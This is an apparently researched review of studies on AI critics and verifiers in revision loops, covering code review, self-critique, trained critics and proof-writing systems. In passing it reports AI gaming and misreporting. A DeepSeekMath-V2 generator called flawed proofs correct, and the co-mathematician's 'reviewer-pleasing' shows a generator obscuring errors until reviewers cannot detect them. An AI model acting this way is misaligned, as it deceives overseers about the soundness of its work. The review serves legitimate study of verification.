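Newer models diagnose flaws better. With the same harness and effort setting, GPT-6 Sol found 76% of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 56%. Of the 62 flaws that only one of them found, GPT-6 Sol found 58. The harness also affected how often a model reported flaws. A security add-on from OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. A harness from Anthropic raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points and produced more findings, but it cost about ten times as much.

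Yang, Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, but they also ran the critics on a version of each change in which the security flaw had been repaired. The number of findings fell by only 4% to 14% for the four models with the highest recall, and by 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining findings were not necessarily false, because the repaired code came from a later version of the project and may have had other real faults. But if a loop ran until one of these four stronger critics reported no findings, repairing the serious flaw would bring it little closer to stopping.

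A critic can also review its own objections before anyone sees them. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from March, found that such self-reflection raised recall but added noise, especially in a small model, GPT-5-mini. But in *CR-Bench-v2*, the revised benchmark from November, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that self-reflection raised both the detection of known defects and the share of useful comments for all four models they tested.

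The share of defects a reviewer finds still doesn't always predict the share of its comments that are useful. With self-reflection, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 each found about a third of the defects, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8% of the known defects, though 78% of its comments were useful. Pereira and colleagues count style suggestions as useful, so a reviewer could score well on usefulness while raising mostly trivial objections.

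### What programmers do with the objections

Studies of real projects differ widely on how often people act on AI comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 54,713 comments, people had marked 73% of GitHub Copilot's as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

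Much of the gap comes from the teams counting different things. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and may only mean that someone wanted it out of the way, whereas a suggestion counts as adopted only if it, or something close to it, ends up in the project. Zhong and colleagues' data also end in November 2025, so the reviewers they cover are now at least a year old.

The reasons people give for leaving a comment unresolved are more informative. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 such discussions. In 67 of them, the programmer said the comment was wrong. In 112, the code was intentional, which the critic couldn't have known or had failed to find out. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. Only 11 programmers dismissed a comment as worthless, but most unresolved comments got no reply, and people may ignore a trivial comment more often than they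 argue with it.

An AI generator won't reliably ignore such comments. If it accepts an objection to something the programmer did intentionally, it undoes that choice. Zhong and colleagues found that accepted suggestions from AI reviewers increased the size and complexity of the code more than those from people did. More code gives the critic more to object to in the next round.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tried to link noisy AI reviews to failed pull requests. Pull requests with only AI reviewers were merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those with only human reviewers. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed, most comments contained no keyword for a significant problem. But they did not run the same count on merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. Projects may also leave less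 promising work to AI reviewers, so the study doesn't show that noisy criticism causes people to abandon pull requests.

### Critics that approve bad work

A critic that rarely raises false alarms may simply approve almost everything. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 both wrote and checked plans for stacking blocks in a required order. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. An exact plan-checking program then found that 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid. GPT-4 had approved 38 of those 45 and rejected one of the 55 valid plans.

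The first figure makes GPT-4's checking look worse than it was, because the loop stopped at the first approval and the count left out invalid plans that GPT-4 had caught along the way. But people who use the loop rely on the final plans, and 38 of the 92 approved plans did not work. The loop seldom stalled but often reached false closure. It solved 55 of 100 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 when the exact program did the checking.

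In a smaller test with the exact program, GPT-4 solved 43 of 50 problems whether it received only the first error in each plan or all of them.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer verifiers still accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from recent studies. The first two rows below concern the same set of mathematics problems. The third comes from a different test, in which the wrong answers were made by deliberately corrupting right ones.

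| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares the answer with a key | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B, a scoring model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rules tend to reject right answers in an unexpected format, and language models tend to accept wrong answers that look right. The third row is an exception. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on what kind of verifier it is.

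An unchanged verifier can also become less reliable when the generator improves or the problems get harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, and fewer than 1% of those to the easiest quarter. As generators improve, developers may need a stronger critic just to keep the share of wrong answers accepted from rising.

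Current critics also rely too much on the author's account of what the code does. In one example from Yang, He and colleagues, every model approved a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, even though the code did not match the intended behavior given in both a code comment and the description of the change.

### Making each objection pass a test

One way to limit false alarms is to require evidence for each objection before counting it. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) does this for statistical models, which describe how a dataset could have arisen. A language model first proposes ways the statistical model might be wrong and writes each one as a short program that computes a single number from a dataset. In one example, the dataset contains levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses, and the program computes the difference in the spread of those levels between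 basements and upper floors.

The system then uses the statistical model to simulate many datasets and computes the same number for each. If the statistical model is sound, the number from the real data should look ordinary among the simulated ones. The system measures this with:

```
p = share of simulated datasets whose number is
    at least as large as the number from the real data
```

A small p means that the statistical model would rarely produce data like the real data, so the objection stands. But a critic that raises enough objections will eventually get a small p by chance. With 24 independent objections to a sound model and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. Li and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of objections, so each of the 24 would need a p of about 0.2% or less. This keeps the chance of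 any false alarm at or below 5% however many objections the critic raises, but it makes the critic more likely to miss a weak but real fault.

In experiments with sound models, the rate of false alarms closely followed the chosen threshold. In the radon example, Li and colleagues left out the floor where each measurement was taken and added two irrelevant variables as bait. The test reduced 20 critiques to five, four of which correctly pointed to the missing floor variable. The fifth was right that the model did not capture the range of radon levels, but it gave no reason, and the generator responded by adding variables indiscriminately. An ordinary AI critic without the test often had the same effect. A true objection can therefore lead to a bad revision if it doesn't identify what to fix.

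The method needs a draft that can generate data, which rules out most essays and proofs. For code, the closest equivalent is a test that fails because of the alleged bug. Critics rarely run such tests on their own. Yang, He and colleagues found that critics ran code in only 8% of their steps. Proof-writing systems instead use a second check, called meta-verification, to decide whether the critic's objections are real.

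None of these tests removes trivial objections. A statistical model can differ from the data by an amount too small to matter, and with enough data an objection based on that difference will still pass the test. The acceptance rule also needs a severity threshold to keep such objections from blocking a draft.

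## What repeated revision does to an answer

Even a correct and serious objection improves a draft only if the generator can act on it. Few experiments track individual objections through a loop. Most measure the share of wrong answers that a round of revision corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong, which are the rates p and q of the two-state model.

### Loops that did worse than the first guess

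In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often missed their own errors, and that revision could lower accuracy. They had models reconsider their answers over two rounds, on school mathematics, common-sense questions and factual questions, and compared the answers that changed with those that didn't. The findings challenged early hopes for self-correction, which rested on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

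In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran longer loops on problems with many possible answers. They extended the block-stacking test in which GPT-4 checked its own plans, and added three tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. In graph colouring, it must colour points so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is the block-stacking task with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

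As in the earlier test, the loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and either GPT-4 or an exact program judged the attempts. When revising, GPT-4 could see all its earlier attempts and the critiques of them. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

| Task | First guess | GPT-4 judges | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program judges 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
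| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

With GPT-4 as its own judge, the loop did worse than the first answer on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so almost every correct first answer on those two tasks went through an unnecessary revision. In Blocksworld, the one task where the loop helped, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

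These error rates imply different failures for different tasks. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted only 0.5% of wrong plans. If its checks were independent, a loop that produced 15 wrong plans in a row would have a 93% chance of stalling, meaning it would run out of rounds without accepting any of them. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10% of wrong answers, so the same loop would have an 81% chance of false closure, meaning it would accept a wrong answer.

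The written objections were unreliable too. In graph colouring, GPT-4 flagged connections that didn't exist and often missed the actual conflicts. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still rejected it.

Current models are much better judges than GPT-4, but if the verifier rejects a correct answer, the loop can still replace it with a wrong one.

### What an exact check contributes

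An exact program never rejects a right answer, so q is in effect zero. The loop stops at the first right answer, and the result can't be worse than the first guess. Because the program makes no mistakes, any problem still unsolved after 15 rounds is one the generator failed to solve. In graph colouring, more than 60% of problems were still unsolved at that point.

In three of the four tasks, telling GPT-4 what its error was worked little or no better than just telling it "wrong". Asking the original question again, with no feedback or history, worked nearly as well as giving feedback or slightly better, except in the Game of 24, where it did modestly worse. But the extra attempts helped little without the program to pick out a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, the results stayed close to those of the first guess.

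They conclude that a language model is best used as a source of ideas for an exact checker. Their Blocksworld result is an exception to the claim that feedback matters little, because naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87. This feedback probably helped because a Blocksworld error suggests a repair. If a plan moves a block with another on top of it, the generator can add a step to remove the top block first. Learning that an expression equals 12 doesn't suggest which expression would equal 24.

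An exact check can also give away the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model told that three of its choices are wrong has only one left. Stechly and colleagues therefore avoided such questions. A loop that uses known answers to decide when to stop can appear to self-correct well in a test, but it won't have those answers for a new problem.

### How gains change from round to round

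Specific objections can let a model revise only the faulty part of an answer. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write plans and another to repair them. The critic is a program that carries out the plan step by step, finds the condition that fails, and identifies the cause, which is a missing step, a step in the wrong place, or a step that undoes an earlier one. If a plan stacks a block before picking it up, for example, the critic identifies both steps. The repair model then edits only that part of the plan.

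The system solved 81.67% of 480 problems at first, and 85.21%, 88.33% and 90.83% after one, two and three rounds of revision. The gain shrank from 17 problems to 15 to 12, but each round still repaired about one in five of the remaining failed plans.

A vision agent's repairs were less steady. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) tested an agent that edits and analyses photographs, with tasks such as blurring the smallest object. Google's Gemini model writes a plan for the editing tools, and a second copy of Gemini compares the result with the instruction and briefly explains any failure. The agent succeeded on about 62% of tasks at the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth.

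| | Failed before revision | Repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, round 1 | 88 of 480 | 17 | 19% |
| Planning, round 2 | 71 of 480 | 15 | 21% |
| Planning, round 3 | 56 of 480 | 12 | 21% |
| Vision agent, second attempt | 38% | 8 points | 21% |
| Vision agent, third attempt | 30% | 5 points | 17% |
| Vision agent, fourth and fifth attempts together | 25% | 4 points | 16% |

The two systems started at about the same rate, but the vision agent's fell to about 8% per attempt by the end. After a failure, it often reworded its plan but kept the same steps. After the third attempt, it mostly reused earlier tool sequences with small changes.

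Some of the vision agent's failures may have been impossible to repair. In about 18% of them, the instruction was ambiguous and the verifier rejected several plausible results. The success rates also depend on Gemini's judgement. Every further attempt adds another chance that the verifier will accept a bad result, so some of the later gains could be false. The figures also aren't fully consistent, because Dixit reports that the agent repaired 25–33% of its initial failures, but a rise from 62% to 79% implies that it repaired about 45%.

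How the generator revises also affects later rounds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared local edits with rewriting the whole plan, using the same first drafts and comparable feedback. Rewriting gained more in the first round but soon levelled off. After three rounds, local edits had gained 9.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for rewriting the plan and 7.3 for rewriting both the plan and the reasoning. A plan may contain several faults, and a complete rewrite can undo earlier repairs that a local edit keeps.

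Without the special training and the exact critic, the same model did much worse, and separate attempts helped it more than revision did. It solved 32.9% of the problems when told to reason step by step, 34.8% with Self-Refine, and 45.8% when its answer was chosen by a vote among three separate attempts.

### Answers that flip in both directions

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) studied answers that models revised in a loop with no outside check. Four small open models each made eight attempts at every problem in five sets of competition mathematics. In each of four rounds, the model rewrote or extended its solutions, criticized the new versions and then corrected them. A vote among the eight final answers decided the result.

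To find out whether the correction step helped, they computed:

```
net benefit = share of attempts that turn from wrong to right
            - share of attempts that turn from right to wrong
```

The answers changed most in the early rounds. For some models, some rounds of correction broke more answers than they fixed. The final votes were still usually more accurate than a vote among eight unrevised attempts.

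A majority vote can become more accurate even when correction leaves fewer individual answers right. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of two problems. On the first, three attempts are right, four share a wrong answer and one has a different wrong answer. If correction fixes one of the four, the right answer wins the vote by four to three. On the second, all eight attempts are right, and correction breaks two of them, but the right answer still wins with six votes. Correction has broken more attempts than it fixed, yet the vote is now right on both problems instead of one. A loop that revises a single draft has no other attempts to outvote a bad revision.

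More rounds didn't reliably help even with the vote. On a set of 40 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% with two, three, four and five rounds. Ministral-8B did best with two rounds, at 45.0%, and scored 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% with three, four and five. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so much of this variation could be chance.

Critiques accounted for only a small part of the improvement. On the MATH test, a vote among eight unrevised attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4%. Four rounds of rewriting and correction without critiques raised this to 55.6%, and adding critiques raised it to 58.0%. The largest gain from critiques, across two models and five tests, was 6.7 points. The revised attempts also used far more computation, so some of the improvement may come from that alone.

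Counting right answers can miss damage to the reasoning. In a geometry problem that Bilal and colleagues present as a success, sides AB and BC of a triangle are equal, so the angles at A and C must be equal. The model's first solution used this fact. In the second round, the critic objected to a faulty argument but blamed it on a right angle that the problem doesn't mention. The corrected solution then wrongly treated the angles at B and C as equal, and the critic approved it in the third round. In the fourth round, the model went back to the correct pair of angles. Its answer was the correct 28 degrees throughout, so the flip rates record no change. If the task had been to write a proof, the second round would have replaced one faulty argument with another.

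Another of the eight attempts at the same problem had the right answer after the second and third rounds, but the fourth round introduced an error that the critic missed. Stopping one round earlier would have kept the right answer, but the critic's comments contained no reason to stop then.

### Better critics for the same generator

The experiments described so far change the verifier, the method of revision or the number of rounds. Testing the effect of a stronger critic requires changing the critic while keeping the generator fixed. Several teams have done this by training the critic with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that lead to good results.

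In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to critique computer programs, rewarding it when a fixed generator then corrected the program. The critic trained on single rounds but also helped in longer loops. On a set of programming-contest problems, using three rounds instead of one raised the share solved from 11.76% to 15.15%, and only 0.85% of answers went from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues found that errors compounded faster from round to round when Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o, which lacked this training, wrote the critiques.

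Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic for successful revision can still make it better at judging right answers and worse at judging wrong ones, or the reverse. When they rewarded the critic for each revised answer that was right, it became too cautious, protecting right answers but correcting few wrong ones. When they gave most of the reward for turning a wrong answer right, it became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but putting more right ones at risk.

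To solve this, they trained the two abilities in turn. The critic first learned to judge whether an answer was right. It then learned to write critiques that led to right answers, while still earning a reward for correct judgements. They compared this critic with one that had only learned to imitate example critiques. They also tested both critics with exact verdicts supplied, so that each only had to give useful advice. The table shows the accuracy of the same generator, based on Qwen2.5-7B, after one revision.

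| Test | First answer | Imitation critic | Imitation critic, exact verdicts | Critique-RL critic | Critique-RL critic, exact verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 65.7% | 78.3% |

On AQuA, the imitation critic lowered accuracy by four points when it had to judge the answers itself, but raised accuracy by five points when exact verdicts replaced its own judgements. Its advice helped, but the harm from its mistaken judgements outweighed that benefit.

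The columns with exact verdicts also show how much the critic's advice matters. Assuming right answers stayed unchanged, the same generator repaired 18% of its wrong answers on MATH with the imitation critic and 32% with the Critique-RL critic. The share rose from 20% to 61% on GSM8K and from 14% to 41% on AQuA, where the verdict alone gives some help because the questions are multiple-choice. The success rate s in the fault-balance model therefore depends on how the critic words its objections as well as on the generator's ability, and a better critic can raise it.

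On MATH, Xi and colleagues found that a vote among answers revised with the Critique-RL critic used computation more efficiently than a vote among three times as many unrevised answers. This is some of the best evidence that a stronger critic can lead to a better result, and it weakens the case for replacing revision with fresh attempts.

The benefit of a more accurate critic was much smaller on harder problems. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level questions, critics based on Qwen2.5-7B reviewed answers from a stronger generator trained for reasoning. With the imitation critic, whose verdicts were right 24% of the time, the generator's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8%. With the Critique-RL critic, whose verdicts were right 51% of the time, it reached 30.4%, only 0.6 percentage points higher.

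The imitation critic's 24% is close to the 21.6% that a critic would score by approving every answer, so most of the eight-point gain with that critic probably came from giving the generator a second attempt. Identifying more wrong answers helps little if the generator can't correct them. The pattern was similar with a different generator on the AIME 2024 competition problems, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 23% to 53% but the generator's accuracy rose only from 12.3% to 13.8%.

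### Critiques that people like and critiques that help

Judging a critique by how good it looks can favor the wrong critic. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, scored each critique by its effect. A generator wrote five revisions based on the critique, and a judge model compared each of them with the original draft:

```
score of a critique = (revisions judged better
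                       + 0.5 × revisions judged equal)
                      / number of revisions
```

If three of the five revisions are better, one is equal and one is worse, the critique scores 0.7. The judge made each comparison twice, once in each order, because order can affect the judgement. Yu and colleagues trained one critic on these scores and another on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. They tested both on drafts from five generators in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

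| Critic, based on Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| Untrained | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Trained on the effect of critiques | 71.0% | 32.3% |

On MATH, training the critic to write critiques that a judge preferred led to worse revisions than no training at all.

People's preferences could mislead too. For question answering, human raters preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques to the other critic's, by 40% to 32.5%, but preferred the revisions based on the other critic's critiques, by 47.5% to 37.5%. There were only 40 such questions, so the difference could easily be chance, but the raters' explanations are consistent with it. Their most common reason for choosing the preference-trained critic's critiques was that they were more thorough, and for choosing the other critic's, that the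 advice was more constructive. Yu and colleagues observe that the preference-trained critic often analysed errors at length but gave vague suggestions, and sometimes criticized the wrong thing.

A critic can therefore become more thorough without becoming more useful to the generator. Yu and colleagues also found that revisions improved more when the generator was more capable, probably because more capable models are better at understanding a critique and following its instructions.

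A much stronger critic may also help a weak generator by including the solution in its critique, so that the generator only has to copy it. With the untrained Llama 3 70B as critic, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.1% to 76.1%, more than with any of the smaller critics. We can learn little from such a result about critics that can find a fault but don't know how to repair it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same critic raised accuracy only from 27.7% to 30.3%, and the untrained 8B critic lowered it to 25.5%, about what random guessing among four options would score.

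The results of these experiments with trained critics include the quality of the answers but not the number of objections in each round. They show that a better critic can improve a draft within a few rounds, but not whether it would run out of objections sooner, since a critic could raise accuracy in every round and still never approve the draft.

### When every objection is correct

The limit set by revision is easiest to see when the critic makes no mistakes. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 competition problems that require constructing a mathematical object with certain properties. In one problem, the object is a table of numbers with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Such a table is hard to find,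 but a short program can check one and, if it fails, report the reason, such as a rank of 5.

In the main test, the models received feedback only on the format of their answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 14 models at the time, was right 60.54% of the time. When it also received the checking program's detailed feedback on its mistakes, its accuracy rose to 66.94%, so it repaired only about 16% of its wrong answers.

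The checking program raises no trivial objections and, if its code is correct, no false alarms. It also catches every wrong answer, although it may report only the first condition that fails. No critic could give more reliable verdicts, yet o3-mini still failed on a third of the problems. The generator can learn that the rank of a table is too high without learning how to build one with a lower rank. A critic that suggested how to construct the object might have helped more.

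Feedback on format raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, more than twice the gain from feedback on the mathematics, because the model could easily rewrite an answer that the program had failed to read. The same kind of feedback to another model, QwQ, did not make its answers easier to read. The share of objections that revision can settle therefore depends on both the kind of fault and the generator.

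Even exact checks can be wrong. Balunović and colleagues later removed five problems from the collection and corrected the checking programs for another five. A loop that used a faulty program could have rejected a correct answer in every round, leaving the generator no way to pass.

Using a newer generator made much more difference than giving exact feedback. In September 2025, GPT-5 scored 82.0% on the same collection. With o3-mini, a loop that accepted only answers the checking program approved would have accepted no answer on about a third of the problems. A looser rule would have let more of these loops accept an answer, but only by accepting wrong ones.

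## Strict verifiers in AI systems that write mathematical proofs

Comparing final answers can't establish that a proof is sound, because a faulty argument can reach the right answer and many problems ask only for a proof. No program can test a proof written in ordinary prose either, so developers of proof-writing systems have worked hard to make their verifiers strict.

The alternative to checking a proof in prose is to translate it into a formal language such as Lean, in which a small program can check every step. The check is then reliable, but the translated theorem may differ from the original. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI system translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the translations satisfied Lean's rules, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. Because translating a research proof also takes a lot of work, many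 systems use language models to check proofs written in prose.

### Training a verifier not to invent faults

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, has a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1. A proof with a sound overall argument but minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with fatal errors or serious gaps scores 0. A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1.

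To train the verifier, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked mathematicians to score a sample of proofs and rewarded the verifier for coming close to their scores:

```
score reward = 1 - |verifier's score - expert's score|
```

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real flaw in a proof. Suppose the expert gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that overlooks the missing case, invents a mistake in the algebra and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. A generator that acts on the objection will rewrite sound algebra and still omit the case.

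Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, a second check of whether the verifier's objections are real and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the ratings. The verifier's reward then became a product:

```
reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating
```

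The format reward is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, the meta-verifier's rating of 0 for the invented algebra mistake makes the whole reward 0, even though the verdict was right.

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Better explanations still matter a lot in a loop, because the generator uses them to revise its proofs. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

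Meta-verification automatically filters out a verifier's false alarms, as human reviewers did with CriticGPT's. Shao and colleagues also used it to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of several meta-checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed fault scored 1. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof its lowest score, that score became its label. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

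The generator needed separate training in honesty. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward therefore has two parts:

```
reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × reward for self-assessment
```

If a proof deserves a score of 0, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for describing its faults accurately and 0 for calling it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. This scheme rewards the generator for acknowledging when it can't solve a problem, which reduces the risk of false closure.

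### Stopping only when every check passes

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues ran a search that begins with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round, the search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report faults. The model writes one revised proof from each pair, which adds 512 proofs to the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

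In 2025, the system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator typically identified the real faults in its own work. So when the search ended on these 24 problems without a proof that passed every check, the proofs usually did contain errors.

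The large pool helps explain why such a demanding rule doesn't stall more often. In the earlier calculation, a sound proof has only a 4% chance of passing 64 independent checks if the verifier wrongly rejects it 5% of the time. But if the pool contains 64 sound proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 91%, an advantage that a loop revising a single draft doesn't have.

The pool also gives faulty proofs more chances to pass. A full search produces more than 8,000 proofs. If all of them were faulty and each check had a 10% chance of catching a faulty proof, about ten would pass all 64 checks. With a 20% chance, the expected number falls to about 0.005. Both figures again assume that the verifier's errors are independent.

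Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician also requires unanimity, but brings in a person when the review stalls. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent divides a research project among parallel workstreams. Each workstream writes a report, and several AI reviewers check its logic, references and code. The reviewers stay the same from round to round, and the report is finished only when all of them approve it. If a workstream can't satisfy them, it refers the problem to the coordinating agent. The system then marks the work as unfinished and warns the user that the report may contain unresolved problems.

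A stalled review can still help the user. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. A reviewer found a flaw in the resulting proof that the generator could not fix, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway and found a "really, really clever proof strategy". The reviewer's critique was precise enough that he saw how to fill the gap, and with his correction the system wrote a complete proof.

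In May 2026, the AI co-mathematician set a record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel workstreams, the compulsory reviews and the tools. The test doesn't separate their effects, and the system probably used more computation than earlier entrants. The system had no user to consult and had to answer within 48 hours even if the reviewers still objected, so the 48% doesn't measure how often an approved report is right.

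### When revision hides a fault

Zheng and colleagues describe two ways their review process goes wrong. One is "reviewer-pleasing", which can happen when the generator can't repair a flawed argument but still has to satisfy the reviewers. It may keep rewriting the argument until the reviewers can no longer detect the error, without fixing it. For example, a first draft might state a false inequality, which a reviewer refutes with a counterexample. A later draft might say only that the required bound "follows from a standard estimate", which gives the reviewer nothing specific to refute.

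Zheng and colleagues call this behavior relatively rare but note that people can find the resulting arguments hard to untangle too. Good typesetting adds to the difficulty because mathematicians tend to associate polish with careful reasoning.

The other failure is a stall, in which the reasoning often degenerates over successive rounds into what Zheng and colleagues call a "death spiral" of increasingly invented claims. They have added safeguards, but language models still frequently disagree with one another. Early users have learned to recognize a workstream in this state and to trust its output less.

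A long stall also gives a faulty draft more chances to pass review. Suppose, with invented rates, that the generator can't repair a certain fault, but each revision has a 5% chance of hiding it from the reviewers. The chance that the faulty draft has passed is 14% after three rounds and 56% after 16. If each revision instead has a 10% chance of repairing the fault and a 5% chance of hiding it, and the loop runs until the draft passes, a third of accepted drafts are still faulty. Extra rounds are therefore a poor remedy for a stalled review. Referring the draft to a person after a few rounds leaves the fault visible, while a better critic could make it harder to hide.

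### Reviewing one claim at a time

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a proof-writing system from a group centered on Peking University, as a loop between one agent that writes a proof and another that checks it. The checking agent looks for skipped steps, confirms that cited theorems exist and apply, and assesses whether an unused assumption points to a missing argument.

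The author keeps a continuous memory, so it can learn from failed attempts, but every submission goes to a fresh referee. Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the referee sees the proof and its references but none of the reasoning that produced them. Liu, who helped develop Rethlas, compares this with journal refereeing, because authors tend to believe their own proofs. A fresh referee can't get used to a weak argument over several rounds, but it may repeat objections that earlier referees considered and dropped, because it has no record of them.

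Rethlas accepts a proof only when the referee reports no critical errors and no gaps, but the referee can miss gaps. Rethlas solved an open problem in commutative algebra, and when a second system, Archon, translated the proof into Lean, it had to fill nontrivial gaps in both the proof and the papers the proof cited. The theorem itself was correct.

A strict rule can also lead the author to follow its wording but miss its purpose. Rethlas requires authors to quote every outside theorem in full. One proof about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, so quoting it would have meant reproducing protected text. According to Liu, the agent instead cited a theorem from a freely available survey, but that theorem did not contain the fact the proof needed. The mistake was small, and the result still held.

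Rethlas stalled on a harder problem about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalize linear independence. It produced drafts in three runs, and its referee rejected them all. Liu reports that Rethlas had confused closely related concepts in these runs. The group's next system, Danus, solved the same problem by having agents submit one claim at a time.

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) centers on a "fact graph" of claims that a verifier has accepted, each with its proof and links to the claims it uses. Several agents work in parallel, each submitting a claim and revising it in response to the verifier's objections until it passes. A fresh verifier judges each submission. For the matroid problem, the graph grew to 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed 499.

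Smaller claims make closure easier. Suppose a proof has 50 lemmas, and a first attempt at each has a 10% chance of containing a fault. A complete first draft has about a 0.5% chance of being free of faults, but each lemma has a 90% chance of passing a perfect verifier at the first attempt. Work on other lemmas doesn't change a lemma that has passed. However, the matroid result doesn't show how much smaller claims helped, because Danus also used seven agents for about 50 hours and consulted a stronger model 13 times.

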